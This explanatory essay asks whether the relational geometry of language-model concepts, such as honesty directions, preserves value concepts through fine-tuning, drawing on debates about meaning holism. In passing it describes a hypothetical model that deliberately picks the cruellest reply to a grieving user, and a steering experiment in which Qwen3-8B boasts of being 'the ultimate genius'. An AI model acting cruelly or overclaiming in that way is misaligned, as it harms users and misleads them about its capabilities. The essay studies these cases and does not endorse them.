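# Whether relational concept geometry can carry stable human values through fine-tuning

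## What does it mean for a value concept to be defined by its relations?

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. In the process, it forms internal representations of the things people write about, including moral concepts such as honesty, care and justice. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a narrower set of data or rewards to make it a better assistant or programmer. Fine-tuning changes the same internal numbers that encode these moral concepts.

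Whether value concepts survive fine-tuning is partly an engineering question and partly a philosophical one, because we can't tell whether a concept has survived without some view of what makes it that concept. One long-established view is that a concept gets its identity from its relations to other concepts. In a language model, the distances and angles among representations, called relational geometry, are a rough counterpart to these relations that researchers can measure. If the philosophical view is right and the counterpart is close enough, researchers could check a model's concept of honesty by measuring its position relative to related concepts, but both conditions need further examination.

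### What follows from calling an act dishonest

Suppose Anna sells a car and hides the fact that its brakes are failing. A neighbour who finds out may call this dishonest. Anyone who agrees will infer other things, such as that Anna meant the buyer to believe something false, or that her word about the mileage is less trustworthy. They also can't comfortably add that she told the buyer everything that mattered. Philosophers call this whole pattern of inferences the word's inferential role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* describes a family of theories on which a word's meaning is its inferential role. On these theories, someone who grasps "vixen" is ready to infer "x is a vixen" from "x is a female fox", and "x is a mammal" from "x is a vixen".

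Wilfrid Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, described three kinds of move that any language needs. A language entry transition goes from perceiving something to a thought about it, as when the neighbour reads the mechanic's report and thinks "that was dishonest". An intra-linguistic move goes from one thought to another, as in the inferences about Anna's word. A language departure transition goes from a thought to an act. In Sellars's example, a speaker thinks "I will now raise my hand" and the hand goes up. Similarly, the neighbour thinks "I will not buy from her" and walks off. Sellars held that the combinations speakers avoid matter far more than the ones they produce, and that a child conforms to these patterns well before she can state any rule, because the adults who train her know the rules and reinforce what fits them.

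This account puts inference at the centre because responding reliably to something doesn't amount to understanding it. A thermostat responds reliably to temperature, and nobody credits it with understanding anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that to have the concept red, one must also know that a red thing is coloured and is not blue. Similarly, a device that lit up whenever somebody lied would lack the concept of lying, because it would draw no conclusions from the lies it detected.

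Defenders of the theory disagree about which inferences count. Normativists count the inferences a speaker ought to make, while naturalists count those she makes or is disposed to make. They also disagree about how much of Sellars's scheme to keep. A "short-armed" version includes only moves within language, while a "long-armed" version adds the entries from perception and the exits into action. This choice matters little for "vixen" but a good deal for a value word. On the long-armed version, what a person does about dishonesty looks like part of what she means by the word, so someone who stopped caring about honesty would to that extent have stopped understanding it.

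### How far the relations reach

Meaning holism is the view that a concept's meaning depends on its relations to all, or very many, other concepts. The dependence spreads this far because each inference from a word leads to another word with inferences of its own. *Meaning Holism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) gives the example of a chain from "squirrel" to "animal" to "koala" to "Australia". A similarly short chain would link "dishonest" to "bank". Atomists hold that each word has its meaning independently of the rest, usually through some causal link to the things it applies to, as "cat" has through cats. Molecularists hold that a word's meaning depends on only a few others. For example, "kill" depends on "cause" and "die", and "dishonest" might depend on "deceive" and "intend" but not on "bank".

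Molecularism is intuitive, but its defenders have to say which inferences belong to a word's meaning and which merely express beliefs about the world. W. V. Quine attacked that distinction in 1951, and philosophers still argue about it. The choice among the three views determines how much fine-tuning threatens a concept's meaning. An atomist need not worry if the concepts neighbouring "honesty" shift, while a molecularist has to monitor a handful of them. A holist has to answer the instability argument, which objects that if holism is true, any change in one concept changes the meaning of the rest. The choice may not be open for language models. People usually associate them with theories that find a word's meaning in its distribution across texts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such theories among those that lead to holism.

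### Concepts as directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Each token becomes a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which the model's successive layers revise using the surrounding text. These vectors are the model's activations. Each layer adds its contribution to what the earlier layers left, and the running total is called the residual stream (*Do You CARE to Generalize?*, 2026). Older systems gave "bank" the same fixed vector whether it meant a riverbank or a place to keep money, but a modern model computes a new vector each time the word occurs. The model therefore has no single stored point for its concept of honesty, and researchers have to extract something stable from many occurrences.

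The usual tool for comparing vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

The simplest way to find a concept direction is subtraction. Collect texts that express honesty and texts that express its opposite, run both through the model, average the activations for each group, and take one average from the other. With two numbers in place of thousands, suppose the honest texts average (1, 1) and the deceptive ones (−1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), and that is the honesty direction. A new activation of (2, 2) has a cosine of about 0.71 with it and so counts as leaning towards honesty, while one of (−2, 2) has a cosine of about −0.71 and counts as leaning towards deception.

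Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *From Stories to Features*. They had two language models write roughly two million short stories in matched pairs, covering 1,036 contrasts relevant to AI safety, including several kinds of honesty and deception and of compassion and cruelty. From these stories they extracted directions in six models of eight to nine billion parameters. With only eight stories on each side, a direction already sorted unseen stories well, but two directions extracted independently for the same contrast agreed at a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. When they split the full thousand stories per side into halves, the resulting directions agreed at 0.994 or better. An honesty direction extracted independently before and after fine-tuning, from a handful of stories each time, will therefore appear to move even if the model has not changed.

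The team also stress that "the pair, not the concept alone" defines a concept's direction. Honesty against deception would presumably give a different vector from honesty against tact. A concept direction is therefore relational, and a finding that the honesty direction stayed stable applies only to the contrast used to define it.

The other common method is to train a probe. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes this as training a small linear classifier on labelled activations, without changing the model. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and turns it into a probability that the text is honest. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. The weights form a vector, which serves as the concept direction. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) compares the two methods. Subtraction uses the average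 position of each group, whereas a probe is trained to tell the groups apart as well as possible.

Both methods assume that models represent concepts as directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong form, on which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, on which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for models of the current type, but grants that directions approximate some concepts well. The weak form is safe but rather uninformative, because any counterexample can be dismissed as a feature it doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues prefer claims that specify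 a model, a place in the model, a feature and a set of test texts. Honesty does fairly well by that standard, since their survey lists truthfulness and honesty among the features that earlier researchers found as directions in three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. Capacity is not a problem either, because *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a network can hold in readable linear form may grow exponentially with its number of neurons.

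When a probe fails to find a concept in a model, the model may still represent a closely related one. Lee and colleagues describe other researchers' probes of a model that had learned the board game Othello. Probes for black and white stones were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 per cent. A probe for honesty could fail in the same way if the model sorts speech by a similar distinction that English has no word for.

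### What training changes

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Nobody instructs the model about honesty at this stage, so whatever concept of honesty it acquires comes from the way people write.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is much the same exercise on chosen material, with the model learning to reproduce given answers, such as good replies to users' requests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is similar to what the parents Sellars describes do with their child. The score can come from people. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) explains that annotators rank several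 answers to the same request, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions then serve as the reward. The score can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct, in which case the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

A model that chases a reward without restraint may drift into strange ways of earning it, so developers commonly add a KL penalty. Arai and Tsugawa give the quantity that training with human rankings tries to maximise, which in slightly simplified notation is

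E[ r(x, y) − β · KL( π_new(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Here x is the request, y the answer and r the reward. The KL term measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. If the reference model was evenly split between "yes" and "no" and the new one says "yes" 60 per cent of the time, the term is about 0.02. At 90 per cent it is about 0.37. The penalty depends only on outputs, and two models could give nearly the same answers from differently arranged activations, so it protects relational geometry only indirectly, if at all.

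### Postage stamps and credit cards

The case for treating this geometry as meaning comes from *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022), which responds to critics who held that a system trained on text alone cannot mean anything because nothing connects its words to the world. The paper uses the example of a postage stamp. Stamps could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or consist of pheromones if intelligent ants ran the post. People don't need to have surveyed all the possible stamps to know that a stamp is, roughly, something one pays for and attaches to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. On this view, the concept is defined by its relations to payment, letters and delivery.

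If concepts work this way, finding out what a model means requires studying how its internal states relate to each other. Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning cannot be determined from the architecture, the training data or the training objective. On this view, a developer who points out that the fine-tuning data contained nothing objectionable has said nothing about what the model now means by "cruel". As evidence that such relations exist, Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of colour space, and work in which researchers translated between languages by aligning two sets of word vectors without a dictionary. They also give "justice" as an example of a word that has meaning but no discernible referent. If relations can carry meaning anywhere, moral vocabulary ought to be a favourable case.

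In the stamp example, people knew as soon as credit cards arrived that they could buy stamps with them. When the concept of payment changes, Piantadosi and Hill write, the meaning of "postage stamp" "comes along for the ride". They count this as a virtue of the theory, and for stamps it is. But if fine-tuning shifts what a model treats as harm or consent, its concept of cruelty may shift too, even if the training never targeted cruelty directly.

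### Nearness is not inference

However, the argument has a gap, because the theory concerns the roles concepts play in reasoning, while much of the evidence concerns their positions in a space. "He lied to her" implies "he was dishonest", but the reverse does not follow, since there are other ways to be dishonest. Cosine similarity cannot represent this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" are also a problem. They appear in much the same sentences, so a model that learns from sentences may well place them close together, even though whatever is hot is not cold.

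*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) reports two cases where similarity does not match category membership. In a vector space that other researchers had fitted to people's judgements of which object is the odd one out, "bee" has a similarity of 0.92 to "bird" and "penguin" only 0.82, though people know that a bee is not a bird. In a space that comes from a language model's representations of word senses, "headlight" is closer to "vehicle" than "sled" is, though people know that a headlight is not a vehicle.

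Rodriguez and colleagues told four language models that one category had an invented property and asked whether another had it too, with questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The models' answers followed category membership in 79 to 90 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50, so they didn't depend on similarity alone. But the models' tendency to answer yes also rose with the similarity between the categories. The correlations were 0.59 to 0.68 when similarity was measured from human judgements and 0.26 to 0.42 when it was measured from word senses. The team traced the behaviour to particular parts of the activations and found category and similarity entangled there. The models were small, and invented properties of birds are very different from a value concept such as justice. Still, the result suggests that relational geometry is evidence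 about a concept's inferential role, but that it can remain intact even when an inference has broken.

Composition poses a further difficulty. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pointed out that one can usually infer "weighs less than three ounces" from "is a pet fish", but not from "is a pet" or "is a fish" alone. If the meanings of phrases come from the meanings of their parts, and inferential roles do not combine in that way, then meanings are not inferential roles. Moral language has many such cases. For example, one can infer that a white lie was probably kindly meant, but not from "white" or "lie" alone. Ned Block replied that "weighs less than three ounces if it's a fish" may simply be part of the role of "pet", and that only someone who has already rejected holism would exclude it. That seems right as far as it goes, but it makes the role of "pet" very large and therefore hard to measure.

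Piantadosi and Hill conceded in 2022 that models needed better inference and more robust composition. Two years later, in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues offered a fuller account, in which a concept's role includes the computations a system performs on its vectors as well as their distances and angles. These computations can build structure: multiplying the vectors for Virginia and George Washington entry by entry gives a product that can stand for the fact that Washington was born in Virginia, and dividing that product by the Washington vector recovers Virginia. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that many systems of this kind start from random vectors, which don't interfere with one another because they are nearly at right angles, but which for the same reason have no informative neighbours. They still considered it an open problem to find a single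 scheme with both meaningful distances and clean composition. Arai and Tsugawa go further and propose replacing distribution with inference as the basic account of meaning in language models, though they admit that the philosophical theory fits uneasily with systems that work by adjusting numbers.

### Knowing what cruelty is and being cruel

A model can have a value concept, which is a representation of what the value is, without having a value commitment, which is a tendency to act on it. Imagine a model that defines cruelty exactly, judges borderline cases as a thoughtful person would, and can explain why teasing a friend differs from tormenting a stranger. When a grieving user writes to it, it picks the reply that will hurt most. It needs an accurate concept of cruelty to choose that reply so well, whereas a model with a muddled concept would hurt people only by accident.

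A proponent of a long-arm theory of meaning may object that a word's links to action are part of its meaning. But the link Sellars describes runs from "I will" to the deed, and the cruel model still has that link. It has lost an earlier step, from "that would be cruel" to "I will not". We could count this step as part of the meaning of "cruel", but then we would give the same diagnosis to a model that has lost the concept of cruelty and a model that has the concept but no longer treats cruelty as a reason to refrain, even though the two need different remedies.

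An example from Scherbakov and colleagues shows that a model can represent the contrast between honesty and overclaiming and still answer from either side of it. A user asked Alibaba's Qwen3-8B for reasons to prefer it over its rivals. Without steering, the model promised to highlight its strengths. The researchers then steered it by adding a concept direction to its activations while it was writing. When they added the direction for intellectual honesty about limits, the model offered to share what it knew of its capabilities and limitations. When they subtracted the same direction, it said it was "the ultimate genius". They did not retrain the model between these answers, so the contrast was available to it throughout.

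Lee and colleagues draw a similar technical distinction. A probe can read a feature from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that feature to produce its output, and only an intervention such as steering can show that it does. But a model can use its representation of a value without being committed to that value. It may use its representation of honesty every time it marks an essay on ethics, yet never use it when answering questions about itself.

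Fine-tuning a model that has a concept of honesty raises two questions, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is whether the concept is still the concept of honesty afterward. That depends on whether its distances and angles to other concepts, and the inferences the model draws with it, stay close enough to what they were. A shift of the whole arrangement would not change these relations, which is why *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, 2024) separates absolute from differential instability. The second question is whether the model still acts honestly.

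## If meaning is holistic, does one change alter every concept?

Suppose Anna's neighbour reads in the newspaper that her bank hid charges from its customers for years. She now expects bank managers to be dishonest, so the inferences she makes with "dishonest" have changed slightly. So have the ones she makes with "bank" and "manager", and with whatever she connects to those words. If a word's meaning is its whole pattern of inferences, then reading one news story has changed the meaning of much of her vocabulary. Most people find that hard to believe, and this is the main objection critics raise against holism.

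### The instability argument

Fodor and Lepore gave the objection its best-known form in their book *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). Set out premise by premise, it runs roughly like this:

1. A concept's relations to other concepts fix its content.
2. No principled line separates the relations that fix content from the rest.
3. Learning changes some relation of almost every concept.
4. Therefore, learning changes the content of almost every concept.

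Peter Pagin calls the extreme version the "total change thesis", which holds that any change in a language changes the whole of it. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen point out that this would require every word to depend, directly or indirectly, on every other. Even with fewer dependencies between words, holism would still cause trouble if communication requires words to keep their meanings.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several problems that would follow if one change altered every concept. Someone who stopped thinking white lies were dishonest would not have changed her mind, because there would be no single claim that she first accepted and then rejected. Two people arguing about whether white lies are dishonest would mean different things by "dishonest" and talk past each other. Nobody could validly infer anything new, since the words in the conclusion would no longer mean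 what they meant in the premises. People could understand each other only if they already agreed about everything, so they would have nothing to tell each other. Psychologists would also struggle to generalise, because no two thirsty people would ever share the belief that there is a glass of water in front of them. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Meaning Holism* qualify this last point, since a generalisation such as "people choose the option they want more" could hold even if everyone meant something different by the options.

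If the argument is sound, it rules out only some claims about a fine-tuned model. A developer can still say that the model lied less before training than after, because she applies her own concept of honesty to both versions. But it would never be strictly true that the model kept its concept of honesty and stopped acting on it, because every round of training would leave the model with a different concept.

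### Concepts without neighbours

Fodor rejected the first premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* describes him as opposing every version of conceptual role semantics and offering "informational atomism" in its place. On this view, a person's concept of a dog is about dogs because dogs reliably cause her to think "dog". She can revise all her beliefs about dogs and keep the same concept, as long as the causal link holds.

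Atomист theories that define a concept by what causes it have trouble explaining mistakes. On a dark night, a fox may make someone think "dog". If the concept applied to whatever causes it, it would apply to foxes seen at night as well as dogs, and the person would not be mistaken. Fodor answered that foxes cause "dog" thoughts only because dogs do, while dogs would still cause them even if foxes never did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither this account nor any rival has convincingly excluded such mistaken cases from what a concept applies to, and some critics think any solution must appeal to the person's other beliefs, which atomists set out to avoid.

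Causal theories also work far better for "red" and "cat" than for "big" or "unless", and "unjust" seems to belong with the hard cases. Unjust acts have no shared appearance, and someone who spots an injustice in a tax law relies on many beliefs about who earns what and why. Fodor could say that these beliefs only maintain the causal link and are not part of the concept's content. A model trained on text would still need its own link to unjust acts. Whether relations among words could supply one is a separate question about reference.

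A milder view, from Ned Block and Hartry Field, splits a word's meaning into a wide meaning, roughly what the word applies to in the world, and a narrow meaning, which is close to its inferential role. On this view, two people who argue about white lies really do disagree, because "dishonest" applies to the same acts whichever of them is speaking. Fodor and Lepore asked what connects the two kinds of meaning, and why something could not have the narrow meaning of "water" while referring to the number four. The split also does little for stability, because holism remains true of narrow meaning, which guides a person's reasoning and is the part that relational geometry might capture.

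### Which relations count

Molecularists keep the first premise and reject the second, so for them most of a concept's relations can change without changing the concept. Their best case is "and". On Christopher Peacocke's account, having the concept of conjunction means finding certain inferences compelling without needing a further reason, such as the inference from "A and B" to "A". A person who makes these inferences can change her mind about anything else and still mean the same thing by "and". Michael Devitt, another molecularist, held that some inferences can be part of a word's meaning even if others are not.

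Quine's challenge is to explain how anyone could tell which inferences fix a word's meaning. One plausible candidate for "lie" is that whoever lies means to deceive. But a witness might deny in court what everyone there has just watched her do on film. Many people would say she is lying, though she can't hope to deceive anybody, and others would disagree. Both groups speak good English, so the proposed inference seems to be a common belief about lies, open to doubt like other beliefs. Critics of molecularism raise similar doubts about other candidates.

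Fodor and Lepore concluded that if Quine is right, conceptual role semantics is false. Boghossian examined that conditional in *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, noting that many philosophers apparently think Quine was right. He later argued that Quine had refuted only the idea that meaning alone can make a sentence true. Grasping a sentence's meaning could still be enough to justify believing it, and a molecularist can build on that. Topey (2018) is less hopeful in *Quinean holism, analyticity, and diachronic rational norms*, arguing that the Quinean case needs only a very modest holism and that a principled criterion for when a meaning has changed is hard to find.

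The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have become more confident in recent decades that some workable distinction exists, though the matter remains controversial. Even the confident ones have no agreed list of the relations that make up the meaning of "honest". A researcher who wants to monitor a model's concept of honesty can reasonably choose which relations to check, such as those to deceiving, intending and promising, as long as she remembers that she chose them.

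Akeel Bilgrami holds that which beliefs count toward a concept's meaning depends on the occasion. If a host asks whether a guest would like sugar in her coffee, only a few beliefs about sugar matter, such as that it is sweet, and host and guest probably share them. Their other beliefs about sugar may differ widely without getting in the way. The account works less well when speakers disagree, because the belief that divides them is obviously relevant. Bilgrami excludes the disputed belief by stipulation, but each speaker's behaviour will still depend on it. Eric Lormand proposes instead that each symbol has several meanings at once, so that a change in belief can alter some of them and leave the others alone. *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content* (Margolis and Laurence, 1998) examines this proposal.

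One can also deny that learning changes the relevant relations. On Robert Brandom's normative view, meaning depends on the inferences people ought to make. When a chemistry student learns about gold, the inferences she makes change, but the ones she ought to make do not. Some of the inferences people ought to make do change when the facts change. As long as gold costs less than platinum, everyone ought to infer that an ounce of gold is worth less than an ounce of platinum. If gold became more expensive than platinum, that inference would be wrong, but "gold" would still mean the same thing. Applied to a fine-tuned model, the normative view removes the worry about meaning too easily. A model that drew appalling conclusions from "that would be cruel" would still mean what everybody means by "cruel" and would merely be reasoning badly, but its developer would still want to know that its inferences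 had changed.

### Many patterns of use, one meaning

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. An election result depends on every vote, yet one voter can switch sides without changing the winner. Similarly, a concept's content could depend on all of its relations and still stay the same when some of them change. To show that content is unstable, the critic must also assume that the function from use to meaning is one-to-one, so that different patterns of relations always give different meanings.

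Henry Jackman has long argued that a word's meaning can depend on all of a speaker's beliefs without changing whenever one of them does. The notes to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on holism give an example, which borrows an idea from Donald Davidson. Suppose a speaker's words mean whatever would make the largest share of her beliefs true. She used to believe that her favourite coffee mug was in the kitchen, and now believes that it is in the study. The set of objects that makes most of her mug beliefs true is surely the same as before, so "mug" keeps its meaning even though all her beliefs helped to determine it. Jackman's *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism* argues more generally that an account of what words mean can be atomistic while the account of why they mean it is holistic. He thinks that most objections to holism apply only to holism about what words mean.

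Jackman's reply is good, but it isn't available to someone who says that a concept's meaning simply is its inferential role, because that view makes the function from role to meaning one-to-one by definition. To use the reply, she would have to identify meaning with something coarser than the role. According to the notes, holists who loosen the tie between meaning and use in this way may lose their reason for being holists.

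The same choice arises for a language model. In the toy example, the honesty direction is (2, 0), with the activation (2, 2) on the honest side and (−2, 2) on the deceptive side. If fine-tuning tilts the direction to (2, 0.2), its angle to each activation changes slightly, but both activations stay on the same side. The concept has changed if it is the exact geometry, but if it is the way the model sorts cases, these two cases show no change. However, a borderline activation of (−0.1, 2), which was just on the deceptive side, is now on the honest side. Stability therefore depends on which cases we check, and people who disagree about values disagree mostly about borderline cases.

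### Settling for similar meanings

Many holists, including Gilbert Harman and Block, accept that meanings change all the time but say this doesn't matter, because communication and changes of mind require only similar concepts. The neighbour's concept of dishonesty after breakfast is extremely similar to the one she had when she went to bed.

Similarity of meaning seems to require that some meanings stay the same. The natural way to explain why the two concepts are similar is that they share most of their beliefs and inferences. For instance, the neighbour believed yesterday, and believes today, that dishonest people make bad business partners. But she has the same belief on both days only if "partner" and "business" have kept their meanings, and a holist has just denied that they have.

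Paul Churchland thought geometry could explain how concepts can be similar without being the same. In his account, the brain represents a face as a point in a space whose dimensions correspond to features such as the width of the nose. He guessed that real brains use at least twenty dimensions for faces. The more alike people find two faces, the closer together their points lie. Concepts in general would be regions in such spaces.

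Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, thought this restated the old problems in new notation. Distances depend on the dimensions, which someone has to choose. If a space of faces uses the owner's weight instead of the width of the nose, nearness no longer predicts which faces look alike. One could place apples in a space of colours, since typical apples are red, or place red in a space of fruits, since the typical red is apple-red, and the geometry gives no reason to prefer either.

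We also need to explain what makes a dimension stand for redness. If it is the dimension's position in a further space, a regress begins. If it is a causal link to red things, then a causal link to dogs could equally determine what the concept of a dog means, and the space is no longer needed to explain meaning. The objection is fair because it shows how close Churchland had come to Fodor's own view.

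It is also difficult to match two people's spaces. Suppose one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the second person's lacks. Fodor and Lepore say that the geometry doesn't determine how similar their concepts of Nebraska are, because it defines distance only within a single space. They had raised the problem in their 1992 book, arguing that two people share a space only if the dimensions mean the same to both.

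They also doubted that similarity would help much. Lying comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is not true of a comatose Nixon. Similarity between words also doesn't carry over to sentences. "Cat" is similar in meaning to "leopard" in "the leopard is on the mat", since both are felines, and "leopard" is similar to "explosion" in "the explosion caused a lot of damage", since both are dangerous, but cats and explosions have little to do with each other. Believing that a shop sells something similar to diamonds also won't lead a woman who wants a diamond to go in.

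The underlying complaint is that things are always similar in some respect, and that the respect can matter. This applies to value concepts such as consent, which is similar to acquiescence. Both involve someone who doesn't object, and they come up in many of the same conversations. If a model's concept of consent turned into acquiescence, it would still be very similar to the original, but the small difference would be the one people care about. Similarity can still be useful, but anyone who relies on it has to say which comparisons matter, and an overall score doesn't specify them.

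### Comparing networks by their distances

The matching problem has a practical answer, at least on Churchland's own assumptions. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) proposed comparing the distances between points and ignoring the dimensions. If those distances carry the content, two networks represent things in the same way when their points stand at the same relative distances, whatever the axes mean and however many there are.

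To compare two networks, they show both the same stimuli and record each stimulus's activations in the hidden layer, the units between input and output. Within each network they compute the distance between every pair of activations, then they correlate the two lists of distances. A correlation of 1 means that the distances in one network increase linearly with those in the other. Suppose three stimuli lie at distances 3, 4 and 5 from one another in a network with two hidden units, and at 6, 8 and 10 in a network with three. The correlation is 1, even though the second arrangement is twice as large and lies in a space with an extra dimension. Shifting, rotating or reflecting either arrangement would not change the correlation.

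Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks trained to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple from measurements of light at various wavelengths. They used different numerical codes for the measurements in different networks, which they likened to species with different sense organs. The correlations between five networks that used the same code but started from different random settings were above 0.87. Between networks that used any of three different codes, the correlations were above 0.8. When the researchers varied the number of hidden units from three to ten, the average correlation between networks with the same code was 0.934.

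The agreement across codes is less striking because those three codes were already alike. Distances in two of them correlated almost perfectly before training, and distances in the third correlated with both at about 0.6. For a fourth, quite different code, Laakso and Cottrell numbered the samples in the order the data set listed them, which was already colour by colour, and gave the networks only the digits. In the second experiment, the networks that learned from digits agreed with those that learned from light measurements at only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. All the networks had also learned the same five labels. The experiments show that networks which learn the same categories from similar inputs end up with similar geometry.

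Churchland nevertheless called the method a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. In his 1998 paper, he added that one can compare a smaller space with a larger one by finding the smaller inside the larger. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused neural spaces, whose dimensions are neurons, with semantic spaces, whose dimensions are properties such as hardness. They argued that a way of matching brain states does not yet provide a way of matching contents.

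They also gave a counterexample. One person's concept of a rock is placed on three scales, from hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. Another person's concept has the same position on those scales, but she also has a scale for how animate things are, and she considers rocks more animate than turtles. The first space fits inside the second, but nobody would say that the two people have similar concepts of a rock.

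The counterexample works against fitting one space inside another, but it is much weaker against correlating distances, which Fodor and Lepore do not discuss. In the first person's space, a rock is close to a brick and some way from a turtle. In the second person's space, animacy places the rock farther from the brick, so the lists of distances no longer match. Laakso and Cottrell's method would detect this difference if the stimuli included bricks and turtles.

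Their complaint about content still stands, however. Laakso and Cottrell start from Churchland's claim that distances capture meaning, and their method gives no independent reason to believe it. The method also requires both networks to receive the same stimuli, so that each point in one can be matched with a point in the other. This is easy when the two networks are one language model before and after fine-tuning, since a researcher can run the same sentences through both.

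A single correlation can also hide a change in one concept. With 627 colour samples there are 196,251 distances, and each sample is part of only 626 of them. If one sample moved and the rest stayed in place, the correlation would hardly change.

### Stein, Hemingway and an encyclopedia

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen defend the similarity reply for models of word meaning. They answer the objection about choosing dimensions by observing that the dimensions are counts of neighbouring words in a simple model and usually have no interpretation in a neural one. Since the dimensions don't stand for properties such as blueness, nobody has to decide which properties are basic. They answer the objection about matching by locating a word's meaning in its relations to other words, especially those closest to it. One can compare lists of closest words across spaces with any number of dimensions.

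The distinction between absolute and relational drift comes from this question. Rotating a space by a quarter turn moves the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Both vectors have new coordinates, which Grindrod and colleagues call absolute instability. The distance and angle between the vectors stay the same, so there is no differential instability. Grindrod and colleagues argue that only differential instability could threaten communication, and they built models to see how much of it occurs as a body of text grows.

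Their smaller model used Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words but only 5,317 distinct ones. For each distinct word, they counted how often every other word occurred within ten words on either side, and used these counts as the word's vector. Then they added Ernest Hemingway's "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", a story of just under 1,500 words, and counted again.

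"Know" barely moved, and its nine closest neighbours stayed the same and in the same order after the addition. The first five were "understand", "it", "see", "think" and "feel" in the novel, and the cosine between "know" and "understand" went from 0.9523 to 0.9528. The neighbours of "glass" in Stein included "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade". Adding Hemingway's story, which takes place in a café, replaced all nine of its closest neighbours with words such as "saucer", "waiter" and "table".

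Grindrod and colleagues treat the tiny shift in the cosines for "know" as a change in its absolute location, and the unchanged list of its neighbours as the stability that matters. This is slightly off, because a cosine between two words is already a relation. The relations of "know" all changed by minute amounts, as the instability argument predicts, while the order of its neighbours stayed the same. Many sets of distances can produce the same ordered list. So their defence of similarity, like Jackman's reply, relies on a notion of meaning that different patterns of use can share.

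The larger model used Word2vec, which trains a small neural network to predict a missing word from the words around it. Grindrod and colleagues trained one version on 372,194 Wikipedia articles, about 143 million words, and another on the same articles plus the entire Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which added 21 million words. The ten nearest neighbours of "can", starting with "could" and "must", stayed the same except that the last two swapped places. The neighbours of "atomism", which occurs nine times in the Wikipedia sample and 662 times in the encyclopedia, changed noticeably. "Stoics", "metaphysics" and "common-sense" joined the list, and "structuralist", "hegelian" and "dialectics" dropped out.

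| Word | Uses in the original text | Uses in the added text | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| know | 1,405 | 3 | 9 of 9 |
| glass | 2 | 5 | 0 of 9 |
| can | very common | very common | 10 of 10 |
| atomism | 9 | 662 | 7 of 10 |

They conclude from cases like these that a word resists change roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently people use it. The reason is easy to see in the counting model, where a word's vector is the sum of the contexts in which it has occurred. Suppose there are two dimensions, and a word's old uses all point along the first and its new uses along the second. A word with 100 old uses and one new one goes from (100, 0) to (100, 1), and the cosine between its old and new vectors is 0.99995. A word with two old uses and five new ones goes from (2, 0) to (2, 5), and the cosine is 0.37. If the five new uses had matched the old ones, the vector would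 have become (7, 0) and its direction would not have changed.

Consistency of use may therefore matter as much as frequency, as "atomism" suggests. More than 98 per cent of its uses in the combined text were new, yet it kept seven of its ten neighbours, presumably because Wikipedia's writers had already used it in philosophical contexts. Grindrod and colleagues add that a rare word's position can change less in a large body of text, because the positions of the common words around it are already stable. They cite Maria Antoniak and David Mimno, who found that larger collections of text tend to give more stable models.

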